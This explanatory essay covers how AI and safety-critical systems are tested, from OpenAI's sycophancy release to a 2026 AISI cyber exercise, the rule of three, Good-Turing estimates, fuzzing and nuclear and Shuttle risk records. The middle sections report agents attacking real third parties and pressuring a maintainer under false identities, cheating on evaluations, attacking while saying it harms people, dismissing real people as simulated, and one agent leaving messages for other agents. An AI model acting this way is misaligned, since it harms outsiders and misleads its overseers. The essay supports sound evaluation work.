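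OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, and a small number of users in a trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI also had experts talk to the model. Some said it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none specifically flagged sycophancy.

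OpenAI staff had discussed sycophancy before, and the company was researching related problems, but its release process did not include a test for it. The safety tests that could block a release focused on users with harmful intentions.

Testing the parts separately would not have solved the problem either. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

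The programmer Simon Willison (2025) said the biggest mistake in the episode was letting the test results outweigh the experts' doubts. OpenAI concluded that launching was the wrong decision and promised to let qualitative concerns block future releases. The newsletter Interconnects was more sympathetic, noting that odd models are common in AI development and that relying on impressions like the experts' feels risky.

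How much weight the experts' doubts deserve depends on how often they object to a good model, which OpenAI did not report. Suppose 1 in 20 updates has a serious behavioural problem, and experts express unease about 80% of those but also about 20% of the good ones. The probability that an update is bad, given that the experts are uneasy, is then

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 0.17

With these invented figures, five out of six warnings would be false alarms. A warning would therefore be a poor reason to abandon an update, but it would justify spending a few more days talking to it, given how many people would otherwise receive it.

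### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AISI was measuring how well AI agents could attack a simulated computer network to retrieve a protected piece of data. The institute gave the agents internet access to download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the models' full capabilities.

AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations unconnected to the test, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the project's maintainer.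 The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

The exercise measured whether the agents could complete the task, not how they treated outsiders. AISI discovered the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began, when its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. The team running the exercise started reading the agent's activity within minutes, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

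Analysis on paper might have helped. In STPA, a team examines how each action could be unsafe, so it would have had a good chance of considering an agent that acted on something outside the simulated network. It might also have noticed that nobody was monitoring the agents live. AISI acknowledges that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and didn't reconsider quickly enough. It also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models hadn't made the need for that instruction clear.

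Analysis on paper could not have shown that Mythos 5 would do this in about a fifth of its runs. That figure applies only to the unusual conditions of the exercise. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to complete within its limits, though in others the agent had everything it needed.

There had been warning signs a week before the alert, when AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all its cyber evaluations. Afterwards, the institute searched its old records for similar behaviour it might have missed. It had scanned about 40,000 transcripts by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

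### From a surprise to a scored test

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) follows up the incident with 100 simulated cybersecurity tasks in which an agent could complete the task honestly or attack an uninvolved third party. The researchers used a version of Petri to run the tasks offline. They recorded how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to the third party, and the main reason it gave when it didn't.

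| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
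| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but seemingly for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to be too difficult, so a more capable model that reasoned the same way could be dangerous. The researchers found this difference by analysing the models' written reasoning, and could not have seen it from the percentages alone.

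They also replayed the original incident in a simulation. Before each replay, they edited the agent's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With all 16 included, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person. When they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 replays.

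Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and behavior depended on the wording of the question, and it was clear in three models when they were asked only whether the maintainer was real. Still, the result suggests that interviewing a model is no substitute for running it. A hospital that asked its assistant whether it would ever claim to have made a check it hadn't made could get a reassuring answer that didn't predict what the assistant would do.

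### Can a model tell that it is being tested?

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. If it decides that the people in the scenario are imaginary, it may do things that it would not do to real people, and the test will overstate the danger. It may also behave unusually well because it suspects that someone is checking its conduct, in which case the test will understate the danger.

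Järviniemi and colleagues found that some models doubted the test was real. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the results from its tools were fabricated, so its 32% rate may not reflect what it would do on the real internet. Newer Anthropic models often suspected that their conduct was being tested, while Mythos 5 mentioned this possibility in only 2% of runs. The fall from 60% for Mythos 5 to zero for Opus 5.5 could mean that the newer model behaves better or that it is better at spotting tests, and the researchers could not tell which.

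The researchers argue that evaluators should take bad behaviour seriously even when a model says its surroundings are simulated. In the real incident, Mythos 5 described real people as part of the exercise, often for poor reasons. For example, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the software project, though many human programmers use such assistants. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers identified favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. In 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, OpenAI has also found models reasoning that they were in a simulation.

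Another response is to make tests more realistic. According to Quantum Zeitgeist, Petri 3.0 can test a model with the instructions and surrounding software it has in deployment. The hospital could go further and insert invented patients into the assistant's normal queue, so that it would have few clues to tell them from real ones.

Records of real use largely avoid the problem, but the judge can still repeat a model's error if it relies on the model's explanation. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the company's monitoring system would probably not have flagged the attack, because the model's reasoning presented it as harmless.

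### Shared assumptions and narrow scope

Testers with similar backgrounds tend to try similar things, so extra testers help most when they know something the existing team doesn't. Programmers testing the hospital's assistant would probably look for malformed records and malicious instructions, and might never learn that nurses copy doses onto paper when the ward is busy. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes how Microsoft has responded to this problem by bringing universities and regional experts into its testing.

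Automated audits have a version of this weakness too. Järviniemi and colleagues used Opus 5 both to run the simulated scenarios and to classify the results, while Opus 5 and several related models were among those under test. If Opus 5 did not recognise some kind of misconduct, it could have left it out of the scenarios and missed it in the transcripts. Using models from several developers, and having people read a random sample of transcripts as well as the worst-scoring ones, would reduce this risk.

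The scope of a test also limits what it can reveal. AISI's follow-up covered only cybersecurity tasks, and the researchers don't claim that the same rates apply elsewhere. But a wider scope takes more money and attention, and testers asked to look for everything may search only shallowly. One compromise is to give most testers specific harms to look for and let a few follow anything that strikes them as odd. Either way, a search that finds nothing may have missed failures in the system.

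### Harms that no single test can show

Some harms don't appear in any one conversation. Suppose the hospital's guidelines allow two doses of a painkiller, and the assistant always proposes the higher one. Every proposal is correct, so a red team, a scored search and an auditing agent would each pass the assistant. Across thousands of patients, it would cause more side effects than doctors who chose according to each patient's needs. The hospital could discover this only by pooling the proposals and comparing them with what the doctors used to prescribe.

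Other harms take time to develop. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes OpenAI's first explanation of the sycophancy release, in which the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user may give a flattering answer a thumbs-up today but make worse decisions after months of flattery, and a brief trial would record only the thumbs-up.

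Systems can also affect one another. During AISI's exercise, one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found and used what it left. An evaluator who examined each run separately could have seen one agent leave a message and another find an account without realizing that the runs were no longer independent.

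## What does a search that finds nothing show?

Tests that find no failures limit how often a system can plausibly fail. The limit depends on the number of tests and how the testers chose them. Suppose the hospital team gives its assistant 3,000 patient records, specialists check every proposed dose, and none is dangerous. The assistant might still propose dangerous doses, but the team can work out how often it could do so before finding none in 3,000 would be surprising.

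### The rule of three

If the assistant fails on a fraction p of records, it has a probability of 1 − p of handling any one record safely. The probability that it handles n independent records safely is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually reject any failure rate that would give a clean result less than 5% of the time, so the highest rate they can't reject satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

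p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death still can't rule out a death rate of 3%.

For the hospital, 3,000 clean tests give an upper limit of 1 dangerous proposal in 1,000, or 100 a year if the assistant makes 100,000 proposals. The assistant in the earlier risk assessment, which made a dangerous proposal once in 2,000 times, would get through 3,000 tests without making one about 22% of the time.

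The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above 1 in 1,000, at least 95% of tests this size would turn up a failure. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that this particular assistant is below the limit. That probability would also depend on what the team had reason to believe before testing.

The rule applies only if the tests are independent and drawn from the operational distribution, the mix of inputs and conditions that a system meets in real use. If the team made its 3,000 records by rewording the notes of 30 patients a hundred times each, an assistant that got one version of a patient's notes right would probably get the other versions right too. The 3,000 records would then provide little more evidence than 30 independent tests, for which the limit is about 10%.

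Analysts can also misuse the limit by treating it as an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper limits chosen out of caution may make later predictions and decisions worse. According to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, combining several limits compounds the pessimism. Suppose two independent safeguards each pass 300 tests, giving each a limit of 1%. Multiplying the limits gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that both fail. If the analysts began with no view about either safeguard, the chance that the true figure is higher is less than 1%, not 5%. A team that multiplied limits for one design and used best estimates for another could easily choose the worse design.

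### One failure in a billion hours

When the target is very strict, the rule of three requires an impractical amount of testing. Civil aviation has required that some computer systems cause a catastrophic failure less than once in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. To show by testing alone that a system meets the target, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

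Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They used Bayes' theorem and assumed an observer with no prior opinion about the software. If it has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. A thousand hours of testing without a failure therefore support only an even chance of another thousand without one, and an even chance of a billion failure-free hours requires a billion failure-free hours of testing.

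Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Software that just met it would fail on average once in ten billion hours, so waiting for one failure would take about 1.14 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

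Finding and fixing faults during testing doesn't avoid the problem, because frequent faults appear first and the remaining ones are rarer. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so engineers need another long run without failures before they can trust the repaired version.

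Engineers can bring in other evidence, such as a supplier's record. If all ten of a supplier's earlier products met the target, and the eleventh is comparable, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives it an 11 in 12 chance of meeting the target. That leaves about an 8% chance of missing it, which is far too high for a system that must almost never fail. Someone who tests a system for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure must, in effect, have believed in the million hours before the test.

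Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but that engineers can test quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, their ten-billion-hour wait shrinks to about 16 months. The hospital's assistant is such a system, since a computer could run a year's worth of proposals in far less than a year. But somebody also has to decide whether each proposal is safe. Showing that the assistant makes no more than one dangerous proposal a year would take 300,000 clean tests, or 10,000 hours of specialists' time at two minutes per check.

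Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). Faster and cheaper computers had made much more testing feasible, so they were now more concerned about whether engineers could trust the test equipment and the method for checking the answers. They also objected to readers who said they had set a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can afford.

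### Estimating the share of failures nobody has seen

The rule of three applies when the testers find nothing. Often they find several types of failure and want to know how much remains undiscovered. The Good-Turing estimate addresses this. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed it while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher, according to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*. The estimate is

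P(next test reveals a new type) ≈ (types seen exactly once) / (number of tests)

Suppose the hospital team runs 1,000 tests, sorts the failures into types, and finds 12 types that each occurred once. The estimate is 12/1,000, or 1.2%.

This works because any of the 1,000 tests could have come last. If one chosen at random had, it would have revealed a new type only if its failure appeared in none of the other 999 tests. That is true of exactly 12 tests, so the chance of choosing one of them is 1.2%. The next test should be much like the last, so its chance of revealing a new type should be about the same.

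If the tests match real use, about 1,200 of the year's 100,000 proposals would therefore fail in ways the testers hadn't seen. A risk analyst could use this figure as an allowance for unknown causes, but it doesn't show whether the unseen failures are fatal overdoses or misspelt drug names. It also depends on how the team sorts failures into types. If the same mistake occurs once with each of 12 drugs, counting it as 12 types gives an estimate of 1.2%, while counting it as one type gives zero.

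Ecologists use a related formula, called Chao1, to estimate how many species they have missed. It also needs the number of types seen exactly twice. If the hospital team has four of those, the estimate is

12² / (2 × 4) = 18 unseen types

This is better read as a minimum, because types that are much rarer than the ones already seen leave little trace in the data.

### Good-Turing in software fuzzing

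Fuzzing tests software by automatically running it on huge numbers of generated inputs. Many fuzzing runs never cause a crash, so there are no types of failure to count. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) got around this by counting paths, the routes that inputs take through the software's code. He treated a crash on any path as a separate type. A crash that nobody has seen is then one of the undiscovered types, so the chance of discovering a new crash can be no higher than the chance of discovering a new type.

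Böhme illustrated the method with libjpeg-turbo, a widely used library for reading images. After 12 hours the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had occurred exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would find a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours that chance had fallen to about 0.8 in a million, and the expected wait for the next new path had risen from a minute and a half to 15 minutes.

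The estimates of the total number of paths were less steady. At 12 hours, the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths and the Chao1 estimate of the total was about 6,400. At 24 hours, the estimate was about 5,200, which suggested that the fuzzer had found 98% of what it could reach. By the end of the week it had found 5,392, so the 24-hour estimate was too low, and the 12-hour estimate was apparently too high.

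Böhme tested the approach on six programs. For four of them, the average error in the estimated number of paths fell to 10% or less in the first 12 hours, and the other two took 48 hours. He had to measure the error against the number of paths found after 100 hours, but in one program the fuzzer was still finding thousands of new paths weeks later. The estimated chance of a new discovery was more consistent. Ten runs on the same program gave values within the same order of magnitude.

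### Why adaptive search biases the estimate

Good-Turing assumes that the chance of each type stays the same throughout the tests. Most modern fuzzers violate this assumption by design. Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (2024), explain that when an input reaches new code, the fuzzer saves it and alters it to make further inputs. Each discovery therefore changes what the fuzzer tries next. For example, a fuzzer may spend hours producing files that the software rejects at once because they lack a particular number at the start. The fuzzer finds fewer new paths, and the estimate falls. Then one file happens to contain the right number, the fuzzer saves it, and the inputs made from it reach a large part of the program that no earlier input had reached.

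*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the standard estimators substantially underestimate the risk in this kind of search. An engineer who stops when the estimate is acceptable might have needed to search for orders of magnitude longer. The hospital would have the same problem if it applied Good-Turing to the search program that keeps altering the most dangerous records.

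Without adaptation, the estimate can instead be too high. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) studies fuzzing in which the method of generating inputs stays fixed. It counts blocks of code, and a single input can reach many of them. In the paper's example, the hundredth input enters a rarely visited region and raises the number of blocks seen exactly once from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by 100 gives a "probability" of more than 10. Lee and Böhme instead count the three inputs that reached at least one block seen exactly once, and get 3%.

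In seven of eight cases on real programs, the standard estimate's error was larger than the quantity being estimated. The corrected version had about a fifth of the error, and a variant for adaptive fuzzing also did better than earlier methods. Adaptive search leads to underestimates, which are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead engineers to release software too early, while overestimates waste computer time.

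### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Fuzzing researchers learn from tests that find no bugs by recording which code each input reached. This helps little with a language model, because it runs much the same calculation for every request. But a model usually chooses its words partly at random, so a request that produced a safe answer once might produce a harmful one if repeated enough times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability that each request produces a harmful answer, which they call the elicitation probability. They then use the highest values in a small sample of requests to predict the highest value in a much larger one.

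An invented example shows the pattern they rely on. Suppose the hospital team measures the chance of a dangerous dose for each of 1,000 records. The riskiest 1 in 100 records have a chance of at least 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have a chance of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, or by a third. The method assumes that it shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of records grows tenfold:

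| Records | Chance of a dangerous dose for the riskiest record |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ (1 in a million) |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ (1 in 10,000) |
| 10,000 | 10⁻²·⁶⁷ (about 1 in 460) |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹·⁷⁸ (about 1 in 60) |

The last two rows are forecasts. The team would probably have seen no dangerous dose in its 1,000 tests, but over a year it would expect to encounter a record that produces one about 1.7% of the time. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest values in the sample. The approach comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

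The main tests used requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with Claude models from 2024. In forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000, the predicted risk of the worst request was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes tested, the share was 72%. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so some misses were very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to the whole sample.

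Most of these tests measured the probability of one harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller, more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers and searched them for a telling keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one answer in a large number would be harmful. That chance can be high even when no single request is very risky. If each of 100,000 proposals had a 1 in 100,000 chance of being dangerous, the chance of at least one dangerous proposal in the year would be 63%.

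An error of a factor of ten is tolerable when the alternative is to assume that a clean test means zero risk. But the forecasts have so far covered at most a thousandfold increase in scale, whereas developers may need to go from thousands of test requests to billions in use. The researchers also drew the small and large samples from the same source, and didn't test what happens when users start asking for different things or when attackers adjust their requests after seeing what fails.

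### Why an attack success rate is not a failure rate

Red teams and search programs look for inputs that are likely to cause failure, so their success rates can't stand in for the failure rate in normal use. Suppose the assistant proposes a dangerous dose for 40% of patients who have failing kidneys and take a certain pair of drugs, and for nobody else. If 1 patient in 5,000 fits that description, the rate in use is

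1/5,000 × 0.4 = 0.00008

That is 8 dangerous proposals a year. A tester who suspected the problem might make half the test records fit the description and see a failure rate of 20%, which is 2,500 times higher. Both figures are correct, but the 20% is more useful for fixing the fault.

The tester could convert one figure into the other by weighting each kind of record according to how common it is among real patients. This works when the tester chose the mix deliberately. It is much harder with a search program that alters records step by step, or with thousands of contestants who follow their own hunches, because nobody knows how likely the program or the contestants were to try any particular input.

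An attack success rate can also understate the danger, because attackers repeat whatever works. Once somebody publishes a jailbreak, an input that was one in a billion before release may arrive thousands of times a day.

A targeted search that finds nothing is hard to interpret for similar reasons. The rule of three doesn't apply, because the inputs are neither independent nor typical of real use. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search can miss a behaviour by altering the wrong kind of input or by stopping at a mediocre attack when a better one exists. It can also find failures too rare to occur in practice. They suggest using forecasts and targeted searches together, since the two methods rest on different assumptions.

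### Failures that no formula covers

All these calculations depend on the judge's verdicts. If the specialists recognise only half of the dangerous doses they see, a clean result limits the rate of recognised failures to 3/n, but the limit for all dangerous doses doubles to 6/n. If they never recognise a certain kind of failure, a clean result sets no limit on its rate. The assistant's false note about a kidney result would pass all 3,000 tests if the specialists looked only at the dose. It would also add nothing to the Good-Turing count, however often it appeared, because nobody would have recorded it as a failure. Jones and colleagues' method has the same restriction, since somebody has to define the behaviour before measuring its probability.

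The formulas are equally silent about conditions that the tests left out. Suppose 5% of the hospital's patients are children, but all 3,000 test records describe adults. The limit of 1 in 1,000 then holds only for adults. Without assuming anything about children, the team has to allow for the possibility that every proposal for a child is dangerous:

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.051

The limit for the whole hospital rises from 100 dangerous proposals a year to about 5,100. Knowledge of medicine and software makes that figure unbelievable, but the test results don't rule it out. Including children in the sample in proportion to their numbers would help only partly. With 150 children and no failures, the limit for children would still be 3/150, or 2%.

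A team that notices the gap can add more children's records, but it can't add records for a condition it hasn't thought of, such as weights recorded in pounds by a clinic that joins the hospital next year. It also can't sample a condition that doesn't exist yet, such as the pharmacists' trust in the assistant after six months. Littlewood and Strigini observed that the same software can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that engineers could not predict its reliability in one environment from tests in another.

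## How far have risk estimates fallen short, and can they allow for unknown causes?

After years of operation, a risk estimate can be checked against the accident record, which includes accidents from causes analysts didn't list. Nuclear power and spaceflight are two of the few fields with both published estimates and enough accidents to compare with them. In both, the total risk appears to have been several times higher than analysts could have calculated from the causes they understood. Some analysts want to use this shortfall to correct estimates for new systems, but its size depends on how people count.

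### Estimates before the Reactor Safety Study

In the 1960s, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, tried to estimate how likely a major reactor accident was. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes two results that the AEC did not publish. A contractor with very little operating data could say only that such an accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of operation. Another estimate, which combined failure data with judgement, put the chance between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion a year.

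Estimates for single failures varied just as widely. General Electric, which built reactors, estimated a less than 1 in 400 trillion chance that a reactor would fail to shut down after a routine disturbance. Other experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put the chance between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000.

By the early 1970s, regulators had an informal goal of a one-in-a-million chance of a major accident each year, and many assumed that reactors met it. The AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to calculate the chance with fault trees and event trees. His team's 1974 draft put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 17,000 a year for each reactor, about 60 times higher than the AEC had expected. The final Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) put it at 1 in 20,000. Much of the risk came from small pipe breaks, human error and common-cause failures, not from the large ruptures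 that had preoccupied regulators.

### The Lewis review and the industry's reply

Members of Congress had misgivings about the study, so the NRC, which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work, asked seven experts to review it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, found the method sound but the statistics poor. The study's weak treatment of common-cause failures probably biased its risk estimate downward, while its cautious regulatory assumptions biased it upward. The study also overestimated risk by ignoring operators' ability to improvise, which had helped during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant.

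The reviewers could not tell which errors were larger, but they were certain that the study's error bounds were "greatly understated". Rasmussen's team had allowed for a factor-of-5 error, but it had studied only two reactors in detail and applied the results to 100. Many of the others lacked an automatic pump shutdown that had cut the calculated chance of one kind of core melt tenfold.

Lewis and colleagues accepted that nobody could list every possible accident. They cared about omissions large enough to double the overall risk, and none had come to light since the study's publication. Some members of the group thought that missing accidents could multiply the risk by a small factor, but not by ten. Some also admitted to a "nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". The physicist Frank von Hippel doubted that any such analysis could show, with high confidence, that core melts were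 much rarer than experience had already established. By the rule of three, that experience, several hundred reactor-years without a melt, could rule out only rates above about 1 in 100 or 200 per reactor-year.

The electricity companies' research institute, EPRI, agreed with most of the review but thought the study had overstated the risk. Its report concluded that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high, and that the results could not be too low by a factor of 4 or more. Yet even EPRI, which defended the study, judged its error bars too narrow by a factor of 13. *WASH-1400* (1981), an article that compared the study with operating experience, agreed that the study's median could not be low by more than a factor of 4.

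In January 1979, the NRC's chairman sent Congress a policy statement responding to the review (Hendrie, 1979). The commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable. But it supported wider use of PRA and let its staff use the study's figures to compare designs as long as they took the criticisms into account.

### What the study anticipated about Three Mile Island

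Ten weeks later, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The instruments did not show this clearly. The operators believed the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and much of the core melted.

Wellock credits the study with identifying the weaknesses that led to the accident. This is fair as far as the type of accident goes, since it was a small leak made worse by human error, which the study had ranked highly. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation didn't adequately reflect that ranking.

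*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) attributes the melt mainly to inadequate diagnostic equipment in the control room. Rasmussen's team had considered this kind of accident and estimated the chance that the core would not get emergency cooling water, but had not included misleading instruments as a cause. The study's ranking, unlike its figure of 1 in 20,000, gave regulators good reason to study small leaks and retrain operators, and in doing so they might have discovered the problem with the instruments.

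### How many core melts?

Benjamin and colleagues count three core-melt accidents at commercial reactors: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. The world's reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years by the time they wrote, so the rate was 1 in 5,000, or four times the study's estimate. Other ways of counting are possible:

| What to count | Core melts | Rate per reactor-year | Multiple of the 1975 estimate |
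|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents worldwide | 3 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 |
| Reactors that melted, including three at Fukushima | 5 | 1 in 3,000 | 6.7 |
| Accidents worldwide except Chernobyl | 2 | 1 in 7,500 | 2.7 |
| Accidents in the first 4,000 reactor-years | 2 | 1 in 2,000 | 10 |

Chernobyl should arguably be left out, because the study covered American reactors and the Soviet design was very different. Benjamin and colleagues use the last row to argue that the risk in 1975 was between 4 and 10 times the estimate, since the industry later learned from its accidents. Their argument is plausible, but ending the count soon after an accident tends to exaggerate the rate.

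Three accidents are also too few to estimate the ratio precisely. If the estimate of 1 in 20,000 had been right, the expected number of accidents would have been 0.75, and the chance of three or more would have been about 4%. A standard 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,700, so the true rate could have been anywhere from slightly lower than the estimate to almost 12 times higher.

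The ratio also depends on whether the median or the mean is used. The study reported medians. Lewis and colleagues noted that some readers had mistaken these for means, but considered this more a problem of clarity than of statistics. For the skewed distributions that Rasmussen's team used, the mean is higher than the median. If the factor of 5 marks the 95th percentile, the mean is about 1.6 times the median, or 1 in 12,400, and the ratio falls from 4 to 2.5.

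EPRI's best guess fits the accident record less well than the study it criticised. If the study's mean was 12 times too high, the true rate was about 1 in 150,000 per reactor-year, and the chance of three or more accidents in 15,000 reactor-years was below 1 in 6,000. Without Chernobyl, the chance of the remaining two is still only about 1 in 200. EPRI's outer limit, a factor of 4, is consistent with the record.

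All these discrepancies are small compared with the errors in earlier guesses. Regulators had assumed a core melt rate of one in a million, and the observed rate is 200 times that. The study was a large improvement on those guesses, even though it missed important causes.

### Was Fukushima a known risk?

Benjamin and colleagues class Fukushima as a known risk and the other two accidents as unknown or underappreciated risks. At Chernobyl, operators took harmful actions of a kind that risk analyses of the time did not cover. One known-risk accident in 15,000 reactor-years is close to the study's estimate of 1 in 20,000. This suggests that Rasmussen's team got the known risks about right and that the shortfall came from causes it had missed.

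Moving Fukushima to the other group would not change the ratio of 4, because that ratio compares all accidents with the estimate. But it would leave no known-risk accidents, so the record could no longer confirm that part of the estimate and would show only that the rate of known-risk accidents was probably below 1 in 5,000.

The reclassification seems justified, because an accident is underappreciated if analysts list its cause and then wrongly dismiss it. The 1975 study had concluded that earthquakes contributed negligibly to the overall risk, but a tsunami caused by an earthquake disabled the cooling at Fukushima. Lewis and colleagues were not convinced by that conclusion even in 1978. Benjamin and colleagues concede that some people would call Fukushima underappreciated, but reply that a single accident can't rule out that it was an extremely rare event. They are right, but the same applies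 to the other two accidents.

### Early estimates for the Space Shuttle

NASA's early confidence in the Shuttle was even less realistic. When the Shuttle first flew in April 1981, NASA assured the public that it was as safe as a Boeing 747, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*. In early predictive analyses, Wiggins estimated the chance of losing the crew at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 per flight, and Weatherwax estimated it at 1 in 35.

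Challenger broke up on the 25th flight, in January 1986. If the risk per flight had been 1 in 10,000, the chance of losing at least one of the first 25 flights would have been 0.25%. At 1 in 1,000 it would have been 2.5%, and at Weatherwax's 1 in 35 it would have been about 52%. The accident is strong evidence against the lower estimates, though one accident isn't enough to establish the true rate.

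NASA analysts later used what they had learned over 30 years to recalculate the risk of earlier Shuttle flights. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) found that the risk barely fell over the first 25 flights, because NASA had not dealt with its main causes. It then fell in steps, mostly after accidents. Benjamin and colleagues give Hamlin's figure for the first flight as 1 in 12. The redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40%. The risk later rose by about 80%, when NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the external fuel tank and more debris began to hit the orbiter. Changes after the loss of Columbia in 2003 cut it by about 35%.

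More detailed analysis did not necessarily make the estimates more accurate. Two limited assessments before the loss of Columbia gave risks of 1 in 131 and 1 in 234, far below the retrospective figures for the same period. The later full assessment gave a risk between 1 in 161 and 1 in 90, but the Shuttle was safer by then.

The retrospective figure comes from another PRA, not from a measurement. That PRA includes the causes revealed by the two accidents but could still omit causes that never led to an accident. The figure could also be too high if analysts gave too much weight to the accidents that happened. If the risk was 1 in 12 per flight, the Shuttle had only about a 12% chance of completing its first 24 flights safely. But it had about a 37% chance of losing no more than one of its first 25, so the record is consistent with the estimate.

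### How the factor of five arises

Benjamin and colleagues wanted to know how much of the risk a careful analyst could have calculated before the Challenger accident. They took the retrospective model and changed the early-flight probabilities of two events: the failure of a solid rocket motor, which destroyed Challenger, and debris strikes during ascent, which fatally damaged Columbia. They replaced the high probabilities estimated in hindsight with the much lower values that analysts assigned at the end of the programme.

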